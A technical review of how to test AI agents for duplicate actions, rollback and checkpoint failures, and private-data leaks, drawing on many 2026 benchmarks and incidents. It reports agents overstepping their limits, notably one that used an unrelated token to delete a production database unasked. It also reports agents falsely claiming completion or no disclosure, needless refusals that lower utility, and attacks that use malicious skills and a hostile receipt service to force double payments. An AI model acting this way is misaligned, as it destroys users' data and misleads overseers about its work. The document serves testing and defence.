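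Waiting reliably prevents duplicates only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With simulated delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a policy of waiting up to an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes. Letting agents attach an idempotency key to every write operation reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents retried with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1".

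Giving agents a way to check the service can even increase duplicate writes. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated about 30% of unprotected writes when they could check, but only 13% when they couldn't. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who always knew what had happened. A real helpdesk might do less well. The agents' own reports were little help, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

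Automatic retries can repeat an action before the model can check whether it already happened. Li found that a common retry setting, which resends failed requests before the model sees the error, reduced the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Such retries probably explain much of the higher duplicate rate in *UndoBench*, where a baseline with Gemini 3.8 Flash resent failed calls up to three times and produced duplicates in 66% of trials with lost replies.

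Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. With simple retries, the two commercial models in *UndoBench* recovered in 78% of cases when the fault came before any change at the target, but in only 21% when it came after the change and before the reply. Keys on every endpoint raised recovery in the latter case to 97%. In four workflows, a fault interrupted a change halfway through, and neither retries nor keys led to any recovery. Checking first led to recovery in one of the four. In another, a leftover lock file blocked the version-control system Git, and the agent had no permitted way to fix the problem.

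### Scoring the decision to retry

An agent that recklessly retries a payment without a key can still produce one payment and a correct ledger if the original request never arrived. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore evaluates the decision to retry separately from its result. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the service can prove that the original request ended without an effect and can't take effect later. The benchmark then replays each decision in three situations, in which the original request failed, is still running, or finished but isn't visible yet.

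The experiments gave the model a valid key and, in most conditions, also mentioned an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it an unrelated string and not a recommendation, the model did so in only 22 of 40 and left 18 unresolved. Neither wording led to duplicates, so a duplicate count would have missed the difference. When the label was "candidate recovery key", the model used the invalid key 11 times. Retrying with the invalid key succeeds only where the original request failed, and creates duplicates in the other two situations. The test covers four small software tasks and a few chosen phrases, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

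### The wider set of anomalies

Unknown outcomes account for three of the eight anomalies in Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue. The other five can occur even when every reply arrives.

| Anomaly | Example for the invoice agent | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice twice | A key that the bank honours |
| Missing effect | The agent closes an invoice that the bank never paid | An authoritative status query |
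| Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund without knowing whether it paid | A status check before the refund |
| Residue | The company cancels an order but can't recover the deposit | A provisional payment or a reliable refund |
| Premature effect | The agent pays before approval, and the clerk then refuses | A way to hold the payment until approval |
| Contaminated effect | The agent promises delivery to a customer, based on an order that it later cancels | Tracking which actions depend on which |
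| Conflicting effects | Two agents change a supplier's bank details at the same time | A rule for ordering the changes |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier ships goods after a payment that the company then recalls | Control over when the supplier sees the payment |

MCP gives a runtime little information about which protections a tool offers. Its standard annotations let a server label a tool as idempotent, but they have no field for a key or a status query. An experimental MCP feature returns a handle that the runtime can use to check on a long-running task. But if the reply containing the handle is lost, the runtime still doesn't know the outcome.

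Trofimov and Novikov examined the annotations of 98,291 tools on 4,838 public MCP servers. About 74% had at least one annotation, but a single publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and annotated all of them. Of the other publishers' tools, 47% had no annotations. The researchers read the annotations without calling any tools, and some services may offer better protection than their annotations indicate. To find out whether a payment tool honours idempotency keys, a tester has to send the same request twice with the same key and count the payments in the bank's ledger.

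## Tests of rollback

After a lost reply, the runtime's record can show that a payment is in doubt, but a rollback can erase that warning. Suppose the invoice agent saves its state after the clerk approves the €1,840 payment. It then pays the paper merchant and misfiles the next forty invoices, so the company restores the saved state to undo the misfiling. The record now lists the merchant's invoice as approved and unpaid, although the bank paid it an hour ago.

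Engineers use the word "rollback" for at least four operations.

| Operation | What the invoice company does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring saved state | Puts back yesterday's files and agent memory | The bank's ledger and sent emails stay as they are |
| Replaying from a checkpoint | Restores the state and lets the agent carry out the later steps again | The agent repeats payments, or takes different steps |
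| Compensating for an effect | Asks the merchant to refund €1,840 | The merchant refuses, or refunds only part |
| Returning to an earlier software version | Reinstalls last week's runtime after a faulty update | The old version can't read data that the new one saved |

Only compensation tries to repair an effect outside the company's own systems. *Sagas*, a 1987 database paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, set out the classic scheme, which splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with another that offsets it. If the company orders paper, pays a deposit and then fails to book a delivery, the runtime works backwards, asking for the deposit back and then cancelling the order. This doesn't restore the earlier state, because the ledger now contains two opposite transfers, the bank may have charged a fee, and the merchant may have turned away another customer. A tester therefore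 has to decide in advance which differences are acceptable, and should make some refunds fail.

Rolling back to an earlier software version requires a compatibility test. The tester can start payments under the new version, reinstall the old one, and check whether it can still identify which payments are in progress.

Research on agents rarely deals with rollback. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep state between sessions. They found a rollback mechanism in 27, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored state. The 27 include systems that only revert the agent's own stored facts and others that compensate for a half-finished workflow. Ding and colleagues consider the ability to undo an outside effect, such as a payment, even rarer. They surveyed mainly research papers, so the count doesn't show how common rollback is in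 commercial products.

### What a checkpoint covers

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems and sorted them by recovery boundary into framework, workspace and virtual-machine checkpoints.

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, makes checkpoints of the first kind. It represents a workflow as a graph of steps called nodes and saves a snapshot after each round of nodes. The snapshot holds the messages, the intermediate results and the list of nodes still to run, but not files the agent has written or programs it has started. When LangGraph resumes from a snapshot, it reruns every later node, including the model calls and tool calls.

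Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, makes workspace checkpoints. After a file change or terminal command, it copies the project's files into a separate Git repository and links the copy to the matching point in the task history. The user can restore the files, the history or both. Restoring them doesn't change running programs or files outside the project. Hermes, another agent with workspace checkpoints, leaves out files larger than 10 MB. Its rollback removes only the latest turn of the conversation, however old the restored files are.

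E2B runs agents in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Its snapshots cover a sandbox's disk, memory and running programs, but not framework records that the developer keeps elsewhere. Restoring a snapshot creates a new sandbox, and several sandboxes can start from the same snapshot. A careless company could therefore end up with two running agents that each hold the same approved, unpaid invoice.

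A rollback can restore less than a product's description suggests. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes each checkpoint of the company's coding agent as a complete snapshot that includes the database, but by default a rollback leaves the database unchanged. Users can choose to include the development database, and must restore the production database through a separate procedure.

Some relevant state is stored outside the agent's computer. The server that runs the language model caches its calculations on text it has already processed, to save work on the next request. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 63 cases in which a rollback abandoned some of the agent's steps. In 25 of them, cached data from those steps changed a protected decision, even though the new request no longer contained the discarded text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every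 failure.

### How a faithful restore can go wrong

Wu and colleagues model an agent system as a set of components, such as the conversation, the workspace and a running tool. Each component changes at its own pace. A checkpoint records the components in a set K, which is the recovery boundary. After a rollback, the system consists of:

- the recorded state of every component in K
- some other state of every component outside K, which may be newer or older than the checkpoint
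- the outside world as it is at the time of the rollback

Each part of what survives a rollback can be genuine even if the combination could never have occurred without the rollback. Wu and colleagues therefore require "execution continuity", meaning that the states, decisions and effects that survive a recovery must fit a history that the workflow allows. A rollback can violate this requirement immediately, for example by pairing a passed check with a file that nobody checked. It can also restore a plausible state that permits a forbidden next step, such as a second payment on a one-time approval.

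The paper describes five failure modes. The examples below adapt them to the invoice agent, and the last column shows how often each occurred in the paper's main experiment.

| Failure mode | Example | Share of 1,735 executions |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state coverage | The agent checks a payment file and records the result. After a crash, the record returns from the checkpoint, but the file returns from an old template that nobody checked. | 67.2% |
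| Inconsistent checkpoint state | The restored conversation dates from after the agent corrected an account number, and the restored file from before. | 28.2% |
| External state mismatch | The restored mailing list includes an employee who has since left, and the agent sends her confidential invoices. | 11.4% |
| Unbound nondeterministic replay | A random spot check finds a forged invoice, but the agent crashes before recording it. After the rollback, a new random sample misses the forgery. | 67.7% |
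| Unrecorded external effect | The bank pays, and the rollback removes the agent's record of the payment. | 2.3% |

For this experiment, Wu and colleagues used 347 tasks: 241 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 106 operating-system, database and simulated-household tasks from AgentBench. They ran every task on five systems with DeepSeek-V4 as the model. After each run, they restored one of its checkpoints at random and repeated later steps where a check required it. The table below shows how many of each system's 347 executions had each failure.

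| Failure mode | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state coverage | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 |
| Inconsistent checkpoint state | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 |
| External state mismatch | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 |
| Unbound nondeterministic replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 |
| Unrecorded external effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 |

The recovery boundaries explain much of this pattern. E2B saves disk and memory together, and the two purely internal failures never occurred there. Hermes and Cline can restore files and conversation to different moments, and the restored files and conversation did not match in about 70% of runs.

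As Wu and colleagues point out, the counts are not a security ranking, because the systems save checkpoints at different times. The timing is unclear for CrewAI, a framework that assigns tasks to teams of agents. The paper attributes CrewAI's lack of external mismatches to checkpoints at the start of a task, but elsewhere describes checkpoints after each completed task.

### What the percentages measure

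The two highest percentages depend on a broad definition. Wu and colleagues mark a state or output as security-relevant if changing it "can cause task failure or alter the task outcome". If an agent solved a programming task and, after a rollback, wrote a different program that didn't work, this would count as a security failure even if no attacker could gain from it. The 67.7% figure for replay therefore mostly measures how often a language model takes a materially different path on a second attempt.

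The number of replays also matters, and Wu and colleagues replayed these cases three times. If a case counted when at least one replay deviated, and each replay had the same independent chance of deviating, a rate of 67.7% would mean that a single replay had about a 31% chance of deviating.

Wu and colleagues also checked all the results by hand and report 98.7% precision and 99.9% recall for their automated analysis. These figures show that the analysis applied the definitions correctly, but not that the findings were dangerous. (Precision was lowest for incomplete coverage, at 96.6%, which implies about 40 false alarms among the 1,166 findings.)

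Wu and colleagues provided better evidence of danger by testing 30 of the findings. For each one, they built an attack that used a malicious skill, a file of instructions that a user adds to an agent, and all 30 attacks succeeded. Someone who can already write part of the agent's instructions could therefore probably exploit many of the findings, though such an attacker may have simpler options.

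Because the test uses one random checkpoint from a finished run, the percentages don't measure the risk per crash or the share of runs with at least one unsafe checkpoint. After a crash, a runtime normally resumes from its latest checkpoint. A random checkpoint is usually older, so files and outside services have had more time to change. Testing a single checkpoint can also miss a failure that another checkpoint in the same run would have exposed.

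The 2.3% rate for unrecorded effects is the figure most likely to mislead. It is low mainly because of the choice of tasks, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Most tasks dealt with local files, databases or simulated rooms, and few had a lasting effect on an outside service. An agent that pays invoices, by contrast, has an outside effect in almost every task.

### Two payments under one approval

Wu and colleagues demonstrated this failure by attacking a LangGraph payment workflow that they modelled on a banking task from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. With the paper merchant's invoice, the attack would work as follows.

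1. The clerk approves the payment of €1,840. LangGraph saves a checkpoint in which the payment is approved but not yet made.
2. The next node sends the payment request, and the bank pays.
3. The same node asks another service for the receipt. An attacker controls that service and returns an error.
4. The node fails before it has finished, so LangGraph doesn't save a new checkpoint.
5. LangGraph resumes from the checkpoint in step 1 and runs the node again. The new request has no key that links it to the old one, and the bank pays another €1,840.

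The attacker doesn't have to alter the checkpoint, forge an approval or break into the bank. An ordinary outage of the receipt service at the same moment could have the same result. It would help to put the receipt request in a separate node, because LangGraph could then save its state right after the payment. But a crash between the payment and that save would still lead to a second payment. (The paper's other two attacks made a Hermes agent release malicious code as verified and a Cline agent forward mail from a real mailbox instead of a test one.)

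Wu and colleagues found that recording an action before taking it didn't make recovery more reliable than recording it afterwards. They tested both orders in 96 small workflows (30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources). In each run, they caused a failure between the action and its record, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. They counted a recovery as failed if it repeated an action that had taken place or skipped one that hadn't. Recovery failed in 90 of 96 cases when the workflow acted first and in 93 when it recorded first.

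Because every fault occurred in the gap, these rates do not measure how often a crash would happen there in practice. The difference between 90 and 93 is too small to conclude that either order is better. The type of error may matter more to the company, because an unpaid merchant will usually complain, while one who is paid twice may keep quiet.

A ledger like Xu's, which marks an interrupted payment as in doubt, helps only if the rollback does not change it. If the rollback also restores the ledger to its earlier state, the entry disappears and the runtime has no record that it needs to check the payment with the bank.

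### Requests that change after a restore

An idempotency key does not prevent a duplicate request if the restored agent no longer has the key. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that creates the key itself, as a random reference. The test used the coding agent Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that detected repeated references. After the agent created a reference and transferred the money, the tester restored the state from before the transfer. The agent then created a new reference, and the bank treated the request as a new transfer. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

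These results are less surprising than they look, because a random reference should be different every time and the restored agent had no record of the first one. In the runs without a restore, the agent had no obvious reason to pay twice. The experiment shows that a restore can make duplicate detection fail. But ten trials with one model and one kind of reference are weak support for the paper's conclusion that agents "inevitably" produce different calls after a restore.

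A key based on the merchant's name and the invoice number would stay the same after the restore, but Stripe would still reject the second request if its details differed from the first, for example if the agent changed the payment note from "Invoice 2214" to "Paper, inv. 2214". The runtime would then still have to find out that the first payment went through.

In a second attack, Zheng and colleagues reused an approval. A dishonest employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. The employee then restores the agent to the moment just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the service checked only the approval's digital signature. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. The list worked because it was outside the agent's recovery boundary.

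As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose a layer between the agent and its tools that would log every irreversible call. After a restore, another language model would compare each new call with the log. If the two calls had the same meaning, the layer would return the stored reply without repeating the action. If the meanings differed, it would block the new call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task.

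Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but not this remedy, which they had not yet built. One open problem is how the comparing model would treat regular payments. If the paper merchant bills €1,840 every month, a model that gives too little weight to the invoice number could wrongly classify the June payment as a repeat of May's.

### A deleted database and two recoveries

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. According to its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held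 the production database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The database's backups were lost too.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Its customers could use the software again, but their reservations from the previous three months were missing. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, but Stripe still had them on file and kept billing them. This is an external state mismatch like the ones in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, which the rollback had not changed.

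Railway recovered the deleted data about three days after the loss. Abdelwahab gives the provider's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and reports that the customer was running again with all its data. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Crane's confirmation in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Neither account compares the recovered records with the originals, or explains how PocketOS merged the recovered data with bookings customers had entered in the meantime.

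PocketOS could not have counted on this second recovery. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the same type of API call deletes data immediately and permanently. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, according to Abdelwahab, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway has since changed the call so customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours.

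### What to check after a restore

Regularly restoring backups can show whether they work before anyone needs them. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, set up such a test after Claude Code destroyed his production database in February 2026, an incident Fortune (2026) also reported. A program now builds a new database from the latest backup every night and counts the rows in one table, as Grigorev (2026) describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

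This test shows that the backup exists and that a database can open it, but checking for missing rows also requires an expected row count. After Amazon's cloud service restored the lost database, Grigorev counted 1,943,200 rows in its answers table. He gives no count from before the deletion, so we can't tell from this number whether the restored table was complete.

A stricter test compares every restored file or row with the saved copy. Even this test covers only the first of the four operations called rollback. A tester has to let the agent resume and examine what it does to find the failures described above. The cases for the invoice agent could include the following.

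| What the tester does | What the oracle checks |
|---|---|
| Restores the state from just before a payment that the bank has already made | The bank's ledger shows one payment, and the runtime marks the invoice as paid |
| Restores only the files, then only the conversation, then both | The agent repeats any check whose result belongs to a different version of the file |
| Changes a supplier's account number after the checkpoint, then restores | The agent pays the current account |
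| Uses an approval, then restores the state from before its use | The payment service refuses to accept the approval again |
| Puts a false statement in the steps that the rollback will discard | The statement has no effect on later decisions |
| Restores the same checkpoint twenty times | No replay pays an invoice that an earlier check had rejected |

The tester should stop the runtime immediately before and after each payment, and restore from both the latest checkpoint and an older one. A random checkpoint is less useful because it will often fall where the agent was only reading invoices, and a replay from there may never reach a payment. The test should also count how many invoices the agent finishes, so that a runtime that refuses to act after a restore doesn't pass.

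An agent that forgets everything after the checkpoint may make the same mistake again, so some information should survive a rollback. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, propose storing general lessons from the abandoned steps in a memory outside the checkpoint. They exclude claims about the agent's current state and treat observations that depended on undone actions as historical evidence that the agent must verify again. For example, the invoice agent could remember that the bank rejects account numbers with spaces, but it should not assume that it has already removed the spaces from the merchant's file, because the restore has put them back.

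A tester can plant one item of each kind in the discarded steps and see which ones the agent still relies on. The tester can use the same method for personal data by deleting a supplier's contact details at the supplier's request, restoring an older checkpoint, and searching the files, memory and logs to see whether the details have come back.

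## Tests for leaks of private data

To tell whether a deleted phone number found in a restored file is a leak, a tester also needs to know who can read the file and what the company may use the number for. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary.

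The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person or company it concerns), the type of information and the rule under which it passes. The invoice agent can send an account number properly in one flow and leak the same number in another.

| | Proper flow | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The invoice agent | The invoice agent |
| Recipient | The company's bank | A rival paper merchant |
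| Subject | The paper merchant | The paper merchant |
| Type of information | Account number | Account number |
| Rule | The merchant gave the number so that the company could pay it | The same rule, which doesn't allow this use |

A test based on secrecy would have to classify the number as either secret or not secret in every context, so it would either count paying the invoice as a leak or allow the number to be sent to the rival. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) raises this objection with the example of an item that a user may share with a family group but not with a colleague. Searching for personal identifiers, such as names and card numbers, has the same weakness and also misses sensitive facts that contain no identifier, such as a merchant's late rent. *PrivaCI-Bench* criticises earlier benchmarks for examining only identifiers. A secrecy test still works for data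 that is sensitive anywhere, such as passwords. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) has one category for such data and another for data that reaches the wrong audience.

A test for privacy leaks needs norms that define which disclosures are wrong. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, had a language model judge each item in three roles, ranging from a person who guards privacy strictly to one who shares freely. They kept an item only if all three roles agreed that disclosure was wrong, then had a model check it against a privacy policy. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, used similar roles and left ambiguous items out of the score. Both benchmarks therefore cover clear cases, and a company must decide the borderline ones itself.

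### Where private data can go

A test suite can look for the merchant's account number in at least six places.

| Place | Example of a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer | The agent emails the number to a rival merchant |
| Tool arguments | The agent sends the whole invoice to an outside currency converter |
| Messages between agents | The payment agent sends the full supplier file to an agent that only checks delivery dates |
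| Memory | The agent saves the number in general notes that it uses for every supplier |
| Logs and error reports | The runtime sends a failed bank request to an outside monitoring service |
| Checkpoints | A saved copy keeps the number after the company has deleted it |

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much leakage a test misses if it checks only final answers. Its 1,000 scenarios covered healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 protected fields, of which the task needed three. Five models from the GPT-4o generation ran each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

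With two agents, private data leaked through the final answer in 27.2% of runs, the shared memory in 46.7% and the messages between the agents in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, data leaked internally but not in the final answer. The paper calls this the share of violations that an output-only audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs. Since 68.9% of runs had a leak somewhere, such an audit would miss about 61% of the leaking runs, which strengthens the paper's case.

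Most of these leaks never left the system. El Yagoubi and colleagues count a leak when an agent receives more data than it needs, which breaches the principle of data minimisation. Sharing too much internally gives an attacker more places to find the data, but it is less serious than emailing the data to a rival. The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as a leak. Its formal definition exempts the fields that a task requires, but a table of definitions treats all protected data in internal channels as unauthorised. Under the table's definition, a scheduling agent would leak data by passing on the name of the patient it has to schedule.

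*ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) compares destinations for data in business workflows. It finds the most over-disclosure in tickets, and considerably more in handoff notes and comments than in the original database records. Agents tend to write complete summaries in such places, so an invoice agent may handle the bank's form correctly and then copy the merchant's details into a ticket that the whole office can read.

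An agent's assurance that it disclosed nothing private is poor evidence that it didn't. *AgentTell* (2026) examined browser agents that revealed private facts through their actions, for example by opening one congregation's registration page, which revealed the user's religion. In 34.5% of 4,663 leaking sessions, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing. A search of the agent's messages might also miss the leak, because the agent revealed the fact by opening the page.

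### What detectors miss and over-report

The simplest detector searches for planted markers, such as an invented account number that occurs nowhere else. A match is strong evidence that the number reached the place searched, but the detector misses partial references such as "the account ending in 4417", translations and encoded copies.

Pattern matching looks for text with a known format and can find data that the tester didn't plant. It has trouble with lookalikes. El Yagoubi and colleagues give the example of a ticket number, TIC-987-65-4321, that resembles a US social security number.

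A model judge checks whether the text reveals a protected fact. It can detect that "being treated for diabetes" discloses a diagnosis code, but its results depend on its instructions. The judge in *AgentLeak* can count "account balance exceeds $50,000" as a leak of the exact balance. Mireshghallah and colleagues instructed their judge to count only values that appear in full, so it would not count that statement as a leak. Leak rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

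El Yagoubi and colleagues tested leak detection on 1,000 labelled pieces of text. Markers alone caught 8% of leaks, markers and patterns together caught 18%, and a model judge caught 93%. The judge also flagged 6.2% of the clean pieces.

Both kinds of error distort the measured leak rate. For example, if an agent leaks private data in 500 of 10,000 completed runs, its true leak rate is 5%.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
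|---|---|---|
| Share of leaks it catches | 60% | 93% |
| Share of clean runs it flags | 0% | 6% |
| Leaks it finds | 300 | 465 |
| False alarms | 0 | 570 |
| Observed leak rate | 3.0% | 10.4% |

Detector A makes the agent look safer than it is. Detector B catches more leaks but doubles the apparent rate, and more than half of its reports are wrong. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them:

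true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For Detector A, this gives 3% / 60%, or 5%. The correction works only if the detector does as well on the agent's leaks as it did on the labelled examples. If a new model paraphrases data that the old one copied, a marker search will find fewer leaks even though the agent discloses just as much.

El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because their detector misses some leaks, but false alarms raise the rates. Their full set of detectors flags 4.8% of clean pieces. If a run contained ten clean pieces and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 39%. An expert confirmed 94 of 100 sampled leaks, which suggests false alarms raised the rates by much less than that.

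Goel and Gurevych limit false alarms in another way. They count a leak only if a text matcher finds it, or if a judge names it and the agent's output supports the claim. On a tenth of their data, this method agreed closely with two human annotators.

### Pairing leaks with useful work

An agent that refuses every task leaks nothing, so a leak rate should be reported with a measure of the agent's useful work. *PrivacyLens* (2024), an early benchmark of privacy in models' actions, tested each model only on the last step of a task that a GPT-4 agent had begun.

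*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on whole tasks in working copies of a discussion forum, a shop and the software platform GitLab. Each of the 246 tasks came with a chat, email thread or note that contained both the information the agent needed and sensitive facts it should leave out. The utility score is the share of tasks completed, and the privacy score is the share without a leak. GPT-4o scored 0.46 for utility and 0.64 for privacy, while an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.35 and 0.90. An agent that gets stuck before it writes anything can't leak in its text, so the Claude agent's higher privacy score may partly reflect the tasks it didn't complete.

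Giving GPT-4o privacy instructions and worked examples raised its privacy score to 0.92 but lowered its utility to 0.42. Zharmagambetov and colleagues attribute most of the lost utility to needless refusals.

The same paper concludes that asking a model whether it may share a fact often overstates how well it protects privacy in practice. The table behind this claim appears to contain a mistake, since its privacy column repeats the utility scores. Using the privacy scores from the main results instead, the claim holds for GPT-4o (0.92 when asked, 0.64 in action) and GPT-4o-mini (0.89 and 0.54), but not for the two Llama models, which scored higher in action than when asked.

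Each of the 117 scenarios in Goel and Gurevych's benchmark, AgentCIBench, lists both items the agent must share and items it must not. They report how often an agent shares everything required, how often it leaks, how often it refuses, and how often it leaks when it doesn't refuse. The last column below is calculated from these rates. It gives the lowest and highest possible proportion of scenarios in which the agent shared everything required and leaked nothing, assuming that an agent that refuses neither shares everything required nor leaks anything.

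| Agent | Shared all required items | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it didn't refuse | Possible share of clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 68–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% | 6–38% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6% | 62.4% | 22.2% | 80.2% | 0–15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 0–2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro would rank first on useful work alone, but it almost never completed the task without a leak. Refusals can also make an agent look safer than it is. One proprietary model leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them and leaked in 32.4% of the rest. The most useful single number for an operator would be how often an agent completes the task without a leak, which can't be calculated exactly from separate averages for useful work and leaks.

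These rates are weak evidence of how often agents leak data in ordinary use, because an automated search generated the scenarios and kept those in which other agents completed the task and leaked. Goel and Gurevych therefore treat the results as a ranking. In the main experiment, each model received the contents of the user's apps as text and wrote one output, so the results mostly measure the model's judgement. A runtime that withheld the irrelevant items could change the results completely.

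### Current agents and repeated use

Guo and colleagues tested complete agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and documents. The agents used these applications through MCP tools. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate. An agent with GPT-6 Astra found the candidate's background check and needlessly included it in the message to the hiring manager.

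The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. The same model's leak rate could differ by more than 10 percentage points between frameworks, so the software around the model also affects how often it leaks data. As in AgentCIBench, the tasks are designed to elicit leaks. A model rewrote the instructions to make over-sharing more likely, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, but the instructions never request protected data.

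Average leak rates were 17.1% for credit-card numbers, 29.4% for social security numbers and 84.7% for personal preferences. A detector that checks only for formatted identifiers would therefore cover the types of data that agents leak least.

Running each task five times raised the leak rates by 4 to 19 points. Mireshghallah and colleagues studied this build-up in more detail, using ten invented people. For each person, the assistant had about 147 personal facts in memory and about 46 tasks to do. The same fact could be necessary in one task and inappropriate in another. The models' failures included giving a divorce case number to a benefits coordinator and telling a hospital's emergency desk about a withheld bonus.

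The violation score is the share of facts that a model reveals at least once where it shouldn't. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the model attempted each task five times. If an agent has a probability p of revealing a fact in one message, the probability that it reveals the fact at least once in n independent messages is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An invoice agent with a 1% chance per message of revealing a merchant's account number would have an 87% chance of doing so within 200 messages.

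The paired score, completeness, is the average share of necessary facts that a model included. GPT-4o had the fewest violations (14.8%) and the lowest completeness (43.9%), which is consistent with a trade-off. But GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B had almost equal completeness (56.6% and 57.6%) despite violation rates of 25.1% and 69.1%, so a model can have far fewer violations without much lower completeness. The later paper *It Takes Two* (2026) used training to keep a small model's violations on this benchmark below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained model. That figure alone doesn't show whether the trained model still shared what the tasks required. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that a large part of the released data has empty labels, which may make independent checks difficult.

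### A leak that occurs only during an error

The invoice agent may handle a successful payment correctly but leak private data when a payment fails. Suppose the bank rejects a batch of ten payments and returns the whole request in its error message. The runtime writes the message to a log that an outside company stores. The agent then forwards the message to the paper merchant to explain the delay, and the merchant can read nine other suppliers' account numbers.

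*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that error messages from one agent's tools can end up in a conversation history that other agents read, and that logged tool parameters may contain customer data. Privacy benchmarks can easily miss such leaks. For example, El Yagoubi and colleagues excluded runs that timed out or ended in a framework error. This removed only 21 of 5,000 runs, too few to change the averages, but a leak in the error handler would have appeared in runs like these.

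Waiting for errors to occur naturally is inefficient. If the bank rejects 1% of payments, a test of 50 payments has about a 60% chance of including no rejections. The tester should instead plant a different account number for each supplier and run the same invoices with and without an injected fault. If a planted number reaches the log or the merchant only in the runs with faults, the error handling probably leaked it. The faults should include rejections, timeouts, unreadable replies and crashes, because different code may handle each of them.

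A runtime could pass this test by removing everything from its error reports, but after a lost reply it needs the invoice number and idempotency key to find out whether the bank paid. The oracle should therefore check that the report still identifies the payment and that the account numbers are gone. The count of useful work should include payments that the runtime or a clerk resolves using the report.

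### A restored checkpoint that brings back a deleted record

A supplier's sales representative leaves her job and asks the company to delete her mobile number. The company deletes it on Tuesday. On Wednesday, after a software failure, the company restores Monday's checkpoint, which still contains her number, and the invoice agent texts her about a late delivery. The sender, recipient, subject and type of information are the same as last week, but her request has ended the company's permission to use the number.

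A faithful rollback is likely to make an agent use deleted records again. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes ChronoMem, a system that restores whole snapshots of an agent's memory. ChronoMem's evaluation checks whether the agent behaves consistently with the rollback after exposure to later updates. If one of those updates deleted a record, an agent could pass by using that record again.

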